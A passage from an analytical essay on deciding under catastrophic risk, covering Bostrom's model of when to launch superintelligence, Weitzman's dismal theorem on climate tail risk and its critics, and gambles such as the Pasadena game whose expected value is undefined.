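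The advice depends on the assumed burst of progress, which Bostrom argues for but does not measure. It also depends on the developer actually pausing. In the same scenario, a developer who rushed to the capability and then launched immediately for fear of a rival would face the full 20% risk. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on safety work, but he notes that any lead is now a few months.

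Using safety tests to decide when to launch can work better than a fixed pause. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, and a planner who initially has no idea whether that risk is nearer 1% or 99%. In the five-year scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. The best plan is then, like AI companies' trigger-based policies, a rule for responding to evidence, and it works only if decision-makers act on the test results.

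Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one that mattered. A national ban could push work abroad or into military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, capabilities could jump dangerously when it ended. A temporary international ban could also become permanent, and enforcing it might require an oppressive system of control. He gives no probabilities for these failures and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

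### The medical gains and the remaining risks

Several readers in the forum discussion questioned the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He added that in the fuller models, even a lifespan of a billion years would not make immediate launch the best choice in every ordinary case.

A smaller gain in life expectancy would change the result much more. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, using a life expectancy of 60 years in the launch rule lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to 6.4% and lengthens the best delay from eight months to almost 11 years. One reader also doubted that everyone would receive the treatments, since rich people or rich countries might keep them for themselves.

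Another reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom does say in the paper that an anti-ageing breakthrough could justify a much longer wait, because fewer people would die during it. He replied that progress on ageing had been slow but that weaker AI might speed it up, which he took as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. His guess about ageing research is reasonable, but the best launch date depends on it, and he covers the subject far less thoroughly in the paper than he covers safety research.

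Research may also leave some dangers untouched. In Bostrom's basic formula, the risk can fall towards zero, but a system that obeys its owners perfectly could still help them dominate everyone else, as one reader feared. Suppose that research cannot affect half of a 20% risk. A year of waiting would then lower the risk by only about one percentage point, while the loss from waiting would still be two points, so launching at once would be best under the model.

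That recommendation assumes that death is the worst possible outcome. If a catastrophe meant permanent servitude, and that were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the now-or-never limit would fall from 97% to 49%. But waiting is also dangerous, and Bostrom mentioned nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thought the person-affecting standpoint would favour a much slower pace if people could become safe from those and from ordinary causes of death.

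### Preferences and consent

Jan Kulveit objected in the forum that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours delay but concern for elderly parents favours speed, and that AI could explain the world better than anyone does now. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of extinction, which he has not written. This last answer is the weakest, because if living people want humanity to continue, its survival is one of their interests, and a standpoint that counts their interests should include it.

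The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar objection in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom offers survey evidence on this point.

Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority.

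Bostrom's reply to Kulveit partly answers this. He wrote that a surgical patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that one can likewise study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide on it. He is right about the calculation, but the analogy has a problem because a patient risks only their own life, while a launch would also endanger people who had refused. Bostrom himself says that people's interests differ, with the old and the sick gaining from an early launch and the young and healthy from a later one.

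Häggström and Kulveit both expect people to use Bostrom's paper as an argument for speed, while its disclaimers protect it from criticism. Bostrom conceded to Kulveit that this was plausible.

### Future generations

The now-or-never model treats two gambles as equal. The first carries a 97% chance that everyone dies. In the second, 97% of people are certain to die and the rest live for 1,400 years. A forum reader pointed out that the second would horrify almost everyone, yet the first is worse to anybody who cares about future generations, because it would probably leave none. Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing a risky technology to proceed.

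Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting standpoint is correct. He thinks it could form part of a more plausible view, and that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The reader who reran the model did a simple test that supports the critic, supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay rises from eight months to 11 years. By then the risk is about 6%, and those people can still expect to live another 1,008 years.

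Bostrom himself set out the impersonal case in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that delaying advanced technology forfeits an enormous number of potential lives, but that a utilitarian should still put safety before speed, because a small increase in the chance of ever reaching a technologically advanced future is worth more than reaching it sooner.

The same trade-off gives a launch date for a planner who cares only whether humanity survives, and who thinks other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. This planner does not count individual deaths as a reason not to wait, since new generations replace the old. The planner should wait until another year of research would reduce the AI risk by less than the 0.1 percentage points of risk that the year's wait adds. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the planner should launch after 29 years, when the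 risk is 0.9%. Bostrom's planner would launch after eight months, when the risk is still 19%. Both planners agree on how dangerous superintelligence is and how quickly research makes it safer, so better forecasts of either would not settle their disagreement.

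## Weitzman: climate catastrophe and cost-benefit analysis

Jones avoids infinite losses partly by giving extinction a utility of zero, but climate economists often assume that losses grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that cost-benefit analysis can become unreliable under that assumption, because nobody can measure the chance of a climate disaster well enough. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

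Weitzman started with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Averaging 22 published studies, he found about a 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C. Warming could also release greenhouse gases from permafrost and other natural stores, so he raised the estimates to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, over roughly two centuries. He called these figures wildly uncertain. Newer estimates are lower. The philosopher Corey Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, notes that in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the top of its "very likely" range at 5°C, though with less confidence than the bottom.

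### How limited data produce a fat tail

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. The logarithm of future consumption follows a distribution with a known average but an unknown spread. In the simplest case, the distribution is normal, a bell curve with thin tails. Researchers must estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, which represent the findings of scientific and economic studies.

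Each possible spread gives a different bell curve, and the forecast is a weighted average of them all, which is a Student-t distribution. It has a fat tail because the widest curves supply nearly all the probability far from the centre. With about ten observations, the chance of a result falling below the mean by at least five times the estimated spread is roughly 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million under a normal distribution. The tail gets thinner with more observations, but it remains fat for any finite number of them.

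The amount of consumption people today would give up to guarantee one extra unit in the future is proportional to the expected value of C^(−γ), where C is future consumption as a multiple of today's and γ is the risk-aversion coefficient. As the logarithm of consumption falls, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, while the probability of consumption that low shrinks only as a power. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the expected value is infinite for any γ above zero. Weitzman's general proof uses the same comparison for other distributions whose spread is unknown.

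The table compares the two tails for γ = 2. Both give a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level or lower. In the fat tail, the chance that it falls to a hundredth, a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of today's level, or lower, is 1% divided by 2³, 3³ or 4³ respectively.

| Consumption at or below | Value of an extra unit there | Chance, thin tail | Chance × value | Chance, fat tail | Chance × value |
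|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 610,000 | 0.016 | 1 in 800 | 12.5 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 670 billion | 0.0000015 | 1 in 2,700 | 370 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | under 1 in 10²⁰ | practically 0 | 1 in 6,400 | 15,600 |

To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor on consumption. As consumption falls below the floor, the value of an extra unit stops rising. With the thin tail, setting the floor at a hundredth or a ten-thousandth of today's consumption makes little difference. With the fat tail, futures at or below the floor add 12.5 units to the amount people would give up today for a guaranteed future unit if the floor is a hundredth, and 15,600 if it is a ten-thousandth.

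### What the floor does to willingness to pay

Weitzman ties the floor to a number, λ, that measures how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of civilisation ending in a catastrophe. If λ is 100, they would give up about 1% of their consumption to remove a 0.01% risk. Studies of ordinary risks to life suggest a λ of around 100 for a person's own death. The figure for civilisation is presumably much higher, but nobody knows by how much.

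With γ = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) and the utility of consumption c is 1 + λ − 1/c. This equals λ at today's consumption and zero at the floor. A society that faces a probability q of catastrophe would pay a share w of its consumption to remove the risk, where

1 + λ − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − q) × λ, so w = qλ/(1 + qλ).

| λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Payment to remove a 0.5% risk | A 0.01% risk | A 0.0001% risk |
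|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 50% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 99.8% | 91% | 9% |

The 83% figure is Weitzman's own example. For a one-in-a-million risk, the payment ranges from a ten-thousandth of consumption to almost a tenth, and better climate science would not narrow this range. In *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, the philosopher David Frank (2017) points out that economists would first have to decide whether civilisation is worth more than the sum of the lives in it.

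### Doubts about the tail

William Nordhaus built DICE, one of the best-known models of the economics of climate change. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he replied that the theorem depends on special assumptions. He objected to averaging the extreme estimates of 22 studies, because this gives a study with 10 observations as much weight as one with 10,000. He also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that climate sensitivity cannot exceed about 12°C, in which case the distribution of warming has no fat tail.

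However, a limit on warming does not necessarily limit the damage. Antony Millner observes in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) that in the standard models, people would still be consuming something when the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. In DICE, 5°C of warming lowers output by only 6.5%, although the world was about 5°C colder than today in the last ice age. If consumption would reach zero at some temperature that has any chance of occurring, expected utility is minus infinity whenever γ is 1 or more, even without a fat tail.

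Nordhaus also measured the depth of past economic disasters. In data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, output per head fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. If the chance of consumption falling below c shrinks in proportion to c^a, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only when γ is at least a. Nordhaus estimated a at 4.2 for all disasters and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that γ would have to be at least 4 for the expected value to be infinite, which is higher than economists normally observe.

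That conclusion is too strong. Nordhaus added one to an exponent of 3, but his estimates describe cumulative probability, for which the threshold is the exponent itself. For the deepest falls, a γ of 2.4 would be enough. That estimate has a wide margin of error, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. National disasters are also weak evidence about a global one, because a ruined country can still trade with other countries and receive their aid.

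The timing of the damage is a better reason to doubt Weitzman's argument. As Millner explains, the time the climate takes to adjust grows with the square of its sensitivity, so the most extreme warming would arrive very late, and discounting would reduce its weight. Frank reports a study by Simon Dietz that included fat-tailed risks but capped losses at 99% of consumption. Under business as usual, the average damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was $445 with a discount rate of 0.1% and γ = 1, and $346 with a rate of 1.5% and γ = 3. If governments stabilised greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million, the figures were $378 and $224. Discounting still mattered, although Weitzman had suggested that fat tails could outweigh it.

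### Limits on the value of avoiding ruin

Other critics accept the fat tail and change the utility function. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the standard function with γ above 1, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000), which no actual society would do.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Robert Pindyck (2010) compares two distributions of warming by the end of the century, each with about a 10% chance of 4.5°C or more. The chance of at least 10°C is 0.7% under the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1% under the fat-tailed one. In his model, warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. With γ = 2, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is 13 under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the fat-tailed one.

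Pindyck then assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising once warming passes a certain temperature. The table gives results from his model with this limit set at several temperatures.

| Extra consumption stops gaining value at | Consumption lost at that point | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 89% | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
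| 20°C | 95% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 50°C | 98% | 13.0 | 39.3 |
| No limit | – | 13.0 | infinite |

With the limit at 8°C, the thin tail justifies more spending on climate policy than the fat one because it gives a higher chance of 2°C or 3°C of warming. Pindyck is therefore right that the case for strict policy does not need a fat tail. But his model also supports Weitzman, because the spending justified under the fat tail more than triples when the limit rises from 8°C to 50°C.

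Millner proposes a smoother remedy, adding a constant, ν, to consumption inside the utility function so that an extra unit of consumption has a large but finite value even for people with nothing. In his example, the price of a guaranteed future unit changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν rises from 0.001 to 1. It barely changes above 1, so he suggests using values in that range.

He also cites a theorem that, when utility is bounded, sufficiently unlikely events cannot change the ranking of two policies. He concludes that any bound, however large, solves the problem for policy choice. This goes too far, because how unlikely the events must be depends on the bound. Utility is also bounded in Weitzman's floor model, yet eliminating a one-in-10,000 risk in that model can be worth half of all consumption.

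Weitzman anticipated such repairs in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He accepted that economists can easily remove the infinity, but argued that the answer then depends on how they remove it. He added that Nordhaus uses the same utility function in his models, so anyone who rejects it for its extreme results concedes that those models depend on it too.

Millner agrees that the choice of utility function is partly ethical. Low spending on asteroid defence may show that most individuals would not pay much to avoid a remote catastrophe. But if a society adds up everyone's utility, a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total. The standard models also track average consumption, which is a poor measure of a disaster that kills much of the population.

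### From the theorem to a policy

The theorem gives a price for a guaranteed unit of future consumption but includes no climate policy. Nordhaus points out that if nobody can deflect an asteroid, the fat tail of the risk makes no difference to what people should do. Other critics note that an infinite price for the first unit does not mean society should give up everything for it. If society could store some consumption safely, that store would put a floor under future consumption, and the next unit would have a finite price.

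Millner answers that no climate policy offers such a guarantee. In his extension of the theorem, spending on emission cuts instead makes the tail thinner. Suppose that at high temperatures the probability density of warming shrinks as T^(−p) and consumption as T^(−d). Expected utility is then finite only if

p > 1 + d × (γ − 1).

A simple model of climate sensitivity gives p = 2, and DICE uses d = 2, so γ must be below 1.5. Weitzman's damage estimates imply a d of about 6.7, which lowers the limit to 1.15. If γ is above the limit, society should cut emissions until the tail is thin enough. If no policy can achieve this, expected utility does not identify a best policy.

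Nordhaus thought that governments could correct their course as they learned more. Weitzman doubted that they would learn in time, because about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere remains after 100 years and 20% after 1,000. He wanted more research on reflecting sunlight back into space as an emergency measure. He recognised that this remedy also has a fat tail, and asked how to compare the dangers of climate change with those of nuclear power or of storing carbon under the ocean floor. Expected utility cannot rank two options that both have an infinite expected loss, so the theorem provides no way to make that comparison.

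Nordhaus warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over all the possible disasters. Weitzman replied that there were only about half a dozen serious candidates, such as pandemics and nuclear proliferation, and that each might deserve its own analysis. He considered climate change especially worrying. For example, astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to estimate that a huge impact within two centuries is about ten thousand times less likely than 20°C warming, to which he gave a 1% chance. He admitted that his ranking was perhaps "little more than raw intuition".

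Separate analyses would not be enough, however. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if averting each one alone would be worth its cost. Suppose people would give up 40% of their consumption to avert any one of three catastrophes, and averting each one costs 35%. Averting any one is worthwhile, but averting all three would cost 105% of consumption. Dethier adds that removing a climate risk is worth less if something else is likely to destroy civilisation anyway. A model that gives climate change a fat tail and leaves out other dangers can therefore overstate the benefit of climate policy.

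### A dispute about method

Dethier argues that Weitzman and Nordhaus mainly disagree about method. Both believe that a collapse of civilisation is very unlikely and that nobody knows how unlikely. Nordhaus leaves such outcomes out of his main calculations because he cannot estimate their probability. He thinks panels of experts can judge these outcomes better than individual modellers can, and he expects governments to revise their policies as evidence arrives. Weitzman instead includes the uncertainty about their probability in the calculation.

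Weitzman defended his choice with an analogy to fire insurance. If one adviser says that a house needs full cover and an equally credible one says that it does not, the owner should lean towards buying it rather than toss a coin, because lacking necessary cover would be much worse than buying unnecessary cover. Likewise, a policymaker who gives the fat-tailed and thin-tailed views equal weight should lean towards the fat-tailed one. The arithmetic is right, since an even mixture of the two distributions still has a fat tail. But how far to lean depends on the value of avoiding ruin, which nobody can quantify.

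Dethier recommends that economists compare the policies the two methods support and, if these are much the same, prefer Nordhaus's approach because it is simpler. This is sensible, though he may understate how much evidence can still contribute. Better estimates of climate sensitivity, or of the damage from 6°C of warming, could change the recommended policy under either method.

These criticisms undermine the infinite result, because it requires a society that would pay almost anything to remove a vanishingly small risk. The sensitivity to the floor remains, but it matters only for some decisions. Suppose a programme costs 2% of consumption and removes a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. By Weitzman's formula, it is worthwhile if λ is above about 4. That is far below the 100 suggested by people's choices about their own lives, so people could approve the programme without agreeing on the value of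 civilisation. If the same programme removed only a one-in-a-million risk, λ would have to be above about 20,000, and economists have no reliable way to tell whether it is.

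## Gambles whose expected value does not exist

In Weitzman's dismal theorem, only the losses are unlimited, so the expected value is infinitely negative. When gains and losses are both unlimited and both have fat tails, the expected value may be undefined, rather than infinite. The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek published the standard example, the Pasadena game, in 2004.

### The Pasadena game

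A player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. The older St Petersburg game uses the same coin tosses but always pays the player 2ⁿ.

| First heads on toss | Chance | Pasadena payoff | Chance × payoff | St Petersburg payoff | Chance × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
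| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 | 32 | 1 |

In the St Petersburg game, each possible prize multiplied by its probability is $1, so these terms add up to infinity in any order. Anyone who maximises expected value should therefore pay any finite price to play, even though the chance of winning $4 or less is three in four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* calls it absurd to claim that a rational person should pay millions. But the calculation still ranks the game above every fixed sum.

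The weighted terms of the Pasadena game are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Their sum in that order approaches ln 2, or about 0.69, but adding the same terms in a different order can give a different total.

| Order of adding | First terms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One gain, one loss | 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 … | 0.69 |
| Two gains, one loss | 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 … | 1.04 |
| One gain, four losses | 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/3 … | 0 |
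| One gain, sixteen losses | 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − … − 1/32 + 1/3 … | −0.69 |

Reordering the terms can make the total any number, because the gains alone add up to infinity and the losses alone to minus infinity. To reach 1.5, for example, one adds gains until the total passes it (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 = 1.53), subtracts a loss (1/2, leaving 1.03), and repeats. The terms shrink towards zero, so the overshoots do too, and the total converges to 1.5. The coin tosses provide no reason to prefer one order to another, so the game has no expected value. Expected value therefore cannot rank the game against a sure payment, or even against a second copy of itself.

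A gamble can lack an expected value even if its payoffs are symmetric around zero. The Agnesi game can pay any amount v, positive or negative, with probability density 1/(π(1 + v²)), a bell-like curve centred on zero. Counting only payoffs between −M and M gives a value of zero, but counting those between −M and 2M gives a value that approaches 0.22 as M grows.

### Two finite extremes

A high chance of both very good and very bad outcomes does not prevent a gamble from having an expected value. Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of a golden age worth 1,000 units, a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000, and a 70% chance of changing nothing. Its expected value is 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and the order in which the terms are added makes no difference. If the 1,000s were trillions, the expected value would be larger but still well defined. Even a gamble with infinitely many possible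 outcomes has an expected value if there is a limit on how good and how bad they can be.

The survey forecasts of AI's long-run effects have an expected value as long as each of the five outcomes has a finite value. An expected value does not exist only if gains and losses are both unlimited and, when weighted by probability, each add up to infinity. If the Pasadena game stopped after 100 tosses, its expected value would be about 0.69.

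### Wilkinson's argument about the future

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the moral value of the whole future may be unlimited in the way these gambles require, although no casino can pay out without limit. He starts from three moral premises. The first, impartiality, is that a life counts equally whenever and wherever someone lives it. The second, additivity, is that one outcome is better than another if the values of all the lives in it add up to more. The third is that the better option is the one with the higher expected total.

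The simplest version of the argument is that somebody may one day play a Pasadena game with moral stakes. If the chance of this is above zero, the expected value of the whole future is also undefined, because multiplying an undefined sum by a small probability leaves it undefined. Wilkinson does not find this version compelling, because people may know that physics rules the game out, and because someone can treat every outcome as possible without giving a positive probability to every strange distribution of outcomes.

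He relies instead on a model of the very distant future, about which people have almost no specific evidence. Life may by then have spread to many clusters, such as groups of galaxies, and the expansion of the universe may have carried them so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach another. Each cluster can die out or found a new one, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. The total value is proportional to the number of years that all the clusters last, added together, and an average year may be either good or bad. Wilkinson replaces the exact distribution with a simpler one, which he calls the Aquila game:

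p(v) = a / (b + |v|^1.5), where a and b are positive constants.

The chance of a total larger than v then falls only in proportion to 1/√v. A total 100 times larger is only ten times less likely, so the chance multiplied by the value grows tenfold. The probability-weighted sum is infinity for the good futures and minus infinity for the bad ones, so the gamble as a whole has no expected value.

Wilkinson says he needs only a small probability that life can grow forever and that no physical event could destroy all the clusters at once. One could also object that civilisations will probably try to make life good, but he answers that this makes the distribution lopsided and still leaves both tails fat.

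The model is more delicate than these replies suggest, because it produces the tail of the Aquila game only if a cluster is exactly as likely to found another as to die out. If founding is more likely, there is some chance that life never ends, which would make the total infinite, and Wilkinson excludes infinite values. If dying out is more likely, the average total is finite. But uncertainty about the rates can still support his conclusion. If a cluster's yearly chance of dying out exceeds its chance of founding another by 0.1 percentage points, each initial cluster leads to an average of 1,000 cluster-years. A gap of 0.01 points leads to 10,000. For someone who thinks all gaps between zero and 0.1 points are equally likely, the average is infinite, so the expected value does not exist once bad futures count as well.

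The moral premises are easier to reject. A planner who discounts the future faster than the clusters multiply can calculate a finite expected value, and so can Bostrom's planner, who counts only people alive today. One could also deny additivity, holding that the trillionth galaxy of happy lives adds less value than the first. But some philosophers use all three premises to argue for prioritizing the far future. By their own standard, saving a child's life would be no better than doing nothing, because neither option has an expected value. Wilkinson considers this absurd and looks for a stronger rule.

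### Stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance can settle some of these choices without an expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it gives a higher chance. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2020) gives the example of two tickets on a fair coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, so the Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket.

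| Ticket | Chance of at least $0 | At least $1 | At least $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Tails | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The Tails ticket dominates, even though the Heads ticket pays more when the coin lands heads. A few philosophers have challenged the rule against choosing a dominated option, but expected utility theory and its best-known rivals include it.

Dominance can also rank some gambles that have no expected value. The Altadena game adds one unit to every payoff of the Pasadena game and so dominates it. Likewise, if saving a child leaves the chances in the distant future unchanged, it adds value to every possible future and so dominates doing nothing. But neither the Pasadena game nor a sure payment of 100 dominates the other, because the sure payment is more likely to yield at least 100 and the game is more likely to yield at least 1,000.

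### Extending expected value

To compare such options, Kenny Easwaran proposed in *Strong and weak expectations* (2008) that the value of a game may depend on its average payoff over many plays. The more often someone plays the Pasadena game, the more likely their average payoff is to be close to ln 2, which Easwaran calls the game's weak expectation. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, objects that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. The objection matters here because humanity has only one future. The method also fails for the Aquila game, since the average of a million plays is no more predictable than the result of one.

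Mark Colyvan suggested comparing options by the differences between their payoffs. The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game in every outcome, so the average difference is 1 and Altadena is better. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* shows that this method also distinguishes the St Petersburg game from a version that always pays one unit more. Both have infinite expected value, so the usual calculation treats them as equally good.

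Colyvan's method gives no answer when one option is a fat-tailed gamble and the other a fixed amount, because the difference between them has no expected value either. Wilkinson points out that policies affecting the risk of extinction pose the same problem, because extinction would fix the value of the future while survival would leave it a fat-tailed gamble. Under his model of the future, the method could support saving a life today but could not compare two AI policies with different extinction risks.

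Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, relies on symmetry instead. The ranking of two gambles should stay the same if every outcome gains the same amount of utility or if all utilities double, and it should reverse if every gain becomes an equal loss and every loss an equal gain. These principles can value a game that pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, with the same chances as before. Its weighted terms are −1, 1, −1, 1, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0 for ever. But after the first toss, the player has either lost 2 or faces the same game with every payoff multiplied by −2. If the game has a value V, then

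V = ½ × (−2) + ½ × (−2V) = −1 − V, so V = −½.

With an added assumption about continuity, the same principles imply that the Pasadena game has a value of ln 2. Goodsell proves that they are consistent with his other axioms, one of which is that any two gambles can be compared. Anyone who thinks some gambles are incomparable will reject that axiom, and the equation above doesn't show that V exists.

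Wilkinson's own solution is to rank the outcomes from worst to best and cut the same small probability from each end. He then calculates the expected value of the rest and lets the cut shrink towards zero. This gives the symmetric Aquila game a value of zero, and a version that uses differences can compare policies with different extinction risks. One drawback is that it violates the axiom of independence, which Goodsell keeps. Under this axiom, mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, should not change which is better. One might also object that equal cuts are arbitrary. Wilkinson answers that only equal cuts give every symmetric gamble a value equal to its midpoint.

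Wilkinson's rule has a much more serious problem in practice. It restores a ranking, but few people would act on that ranking. If good futures are more likely than equally bad ones, the rule ranks any increase in the chance of survival, however small, above saving any finite number of lives today. A planner following it would accept any finite loss to the present generation for an AI delay that made extinction very slightly less likely. Wilkinson suspects that any extension of expected value that preserves its risk neutrality has this implication.

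### Limits on value and probability

Another approach is to limit utility. If utility has both an upper and a lower limit, every gamble has a finite expected utility. Jones's utility function with γ above 1 has only an upper limit, so expected utility can still be minus infinity.

A gamble can lack an expected utility even if utility grows more slowly than value. For the Aquila game, the preprint of Wilkinson's paper suggests using the square root of value as the utility function, but the weighted sum on each side still grows without limit, though very slowly. The cube root works for that game, but for any unbounded utility function, one can construct another gamble that has no expected utility.

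If utility has an upper limit, extra lives eventually add almost nothing to it. Suppose the utility of n billion good lives is n/(n + 10), which never exceeds 1. The first 10 billion lives raise it from 0 to 0.5. Adding 10 billion to a universe that already has 990 billion raises it by only about 0.0001, roughly 1/5,000 as much. The value of saving everyone on Earth would then depend on how many people live in distant galaxies. As with Weitzman's floor on consumption, the answer may also depend on a limit that nobody knows how to set.

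One could instead ignore very small probabilities. A player who ignores outcomes with a chance below 1 in 1,000 counts only the first nine tosses, which makes the Pasadena game worth 0.75 and the St Petersburg game worth 9. Lowering the threshold to one in a billion changes the value of the Pasadena game only slightly, to 0.71, but more than triples the value of the St Petersburg game, to 29.

A bigger problem is that an outcome's probability depends on how finely one describes it. Any future described in enough detail is very improbable, so a rule that ignored every improbable outcome would ignore them all. Applying the threshold to the total probability of the most extreme outcomes would avoid this, but it could exclude risks that matter. With a threshold of 1%, a government that accepted the sceptical forecasters' estimate of a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI would ignore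 that risk.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney argues that dominance can settle many more choices than it seems to, because the total value of the world also depends on things the choice does not affect. He considers a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Taken alone, the gamble does not dominate doing nothing, because it might cause a death and doing nothing would not. But it can dominate if the decision-maker cares about the total value in the universe and is very unsure how much the rest of the universe contributes.

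For any level of total value x, measured in lives, saving two lives lifts the total to x or above if the rest of the universe is up to two lives short of x. Causing one death takes the total below x if the rest is less than one life above x. The range in which the gamble helps is twice as wide as the range in which it hurts, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching x, provided that the probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over a range of three lives. If this condition holds everywhere, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

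Tarsney then varies the chance of saving lives while keeping the chance of one death at 50%. In his example, the decision-maker is 95% sure that the value of the rest of the universe lies within 500 lives of a central value. The table gives the chance of success above which the gamble is better than doing nothing. The Laplace distribution has thinner tails than the Cauchy distribution, which has the same shape as the distribution of payoffs in the Agnesi game.

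| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Positive expected gain in lives | Dominance, Laplace | Dominance, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% | 26.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% | 0.95% |

If the total value of the universe follows a Cauchy distribution, it has no expected value whichever option the decision-maker takes. As long as the stakes are modest, dominance still requires almost the same choice as counting the expected lives saved.

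Tarsney's rule is more lenient about long shots. Suppose someone can either save ten lives for certain or try to secure an astronomically good future, and the middle half of the probability distribution for the value of the rest of the universe spans the equivalent of a billion lives. The long shot can dominate only if its chance of success is above roughly one in 100 million, however large the prize. Below that, Tarsney would permit either choice, so his rule avoids the extreme priority that Wilkinson's gives to tiny changes in the chance of survival. A wider spread lowers the threshold, however, and Tarsney thinks the true spread may be far more than a billion lives.

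Tarsney argues that uncertainty about distant galaxies can affect what someone ought to do on Earth, odd as that seems. He imagines Methuselah, the only conscious being in his universe, who must choose between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Then a box adds or subtracts a random number of happy years, typically thousands. Methuselah can no longer count on 100 good years, and the gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching any given total. This is a convincing reason to gamble, and it applies equally to someone who cares about the total welfare of other people.

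The result is less useful for choices about extinction. Tarsney assumes that the value of the rest of the universe is independent of the choice, but a policy that affects whether humanity survives also affects humanity's future. If terrible futures are possible, making survival more likely also makes those futures more likely, so the safer policy need not dominate. Tarsney also assumes that decision-makers can give every relevant possibility a precise probability, so a government cannot use his theorems to decide which forecasters to believe.

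## The Colorado River: robust decision making

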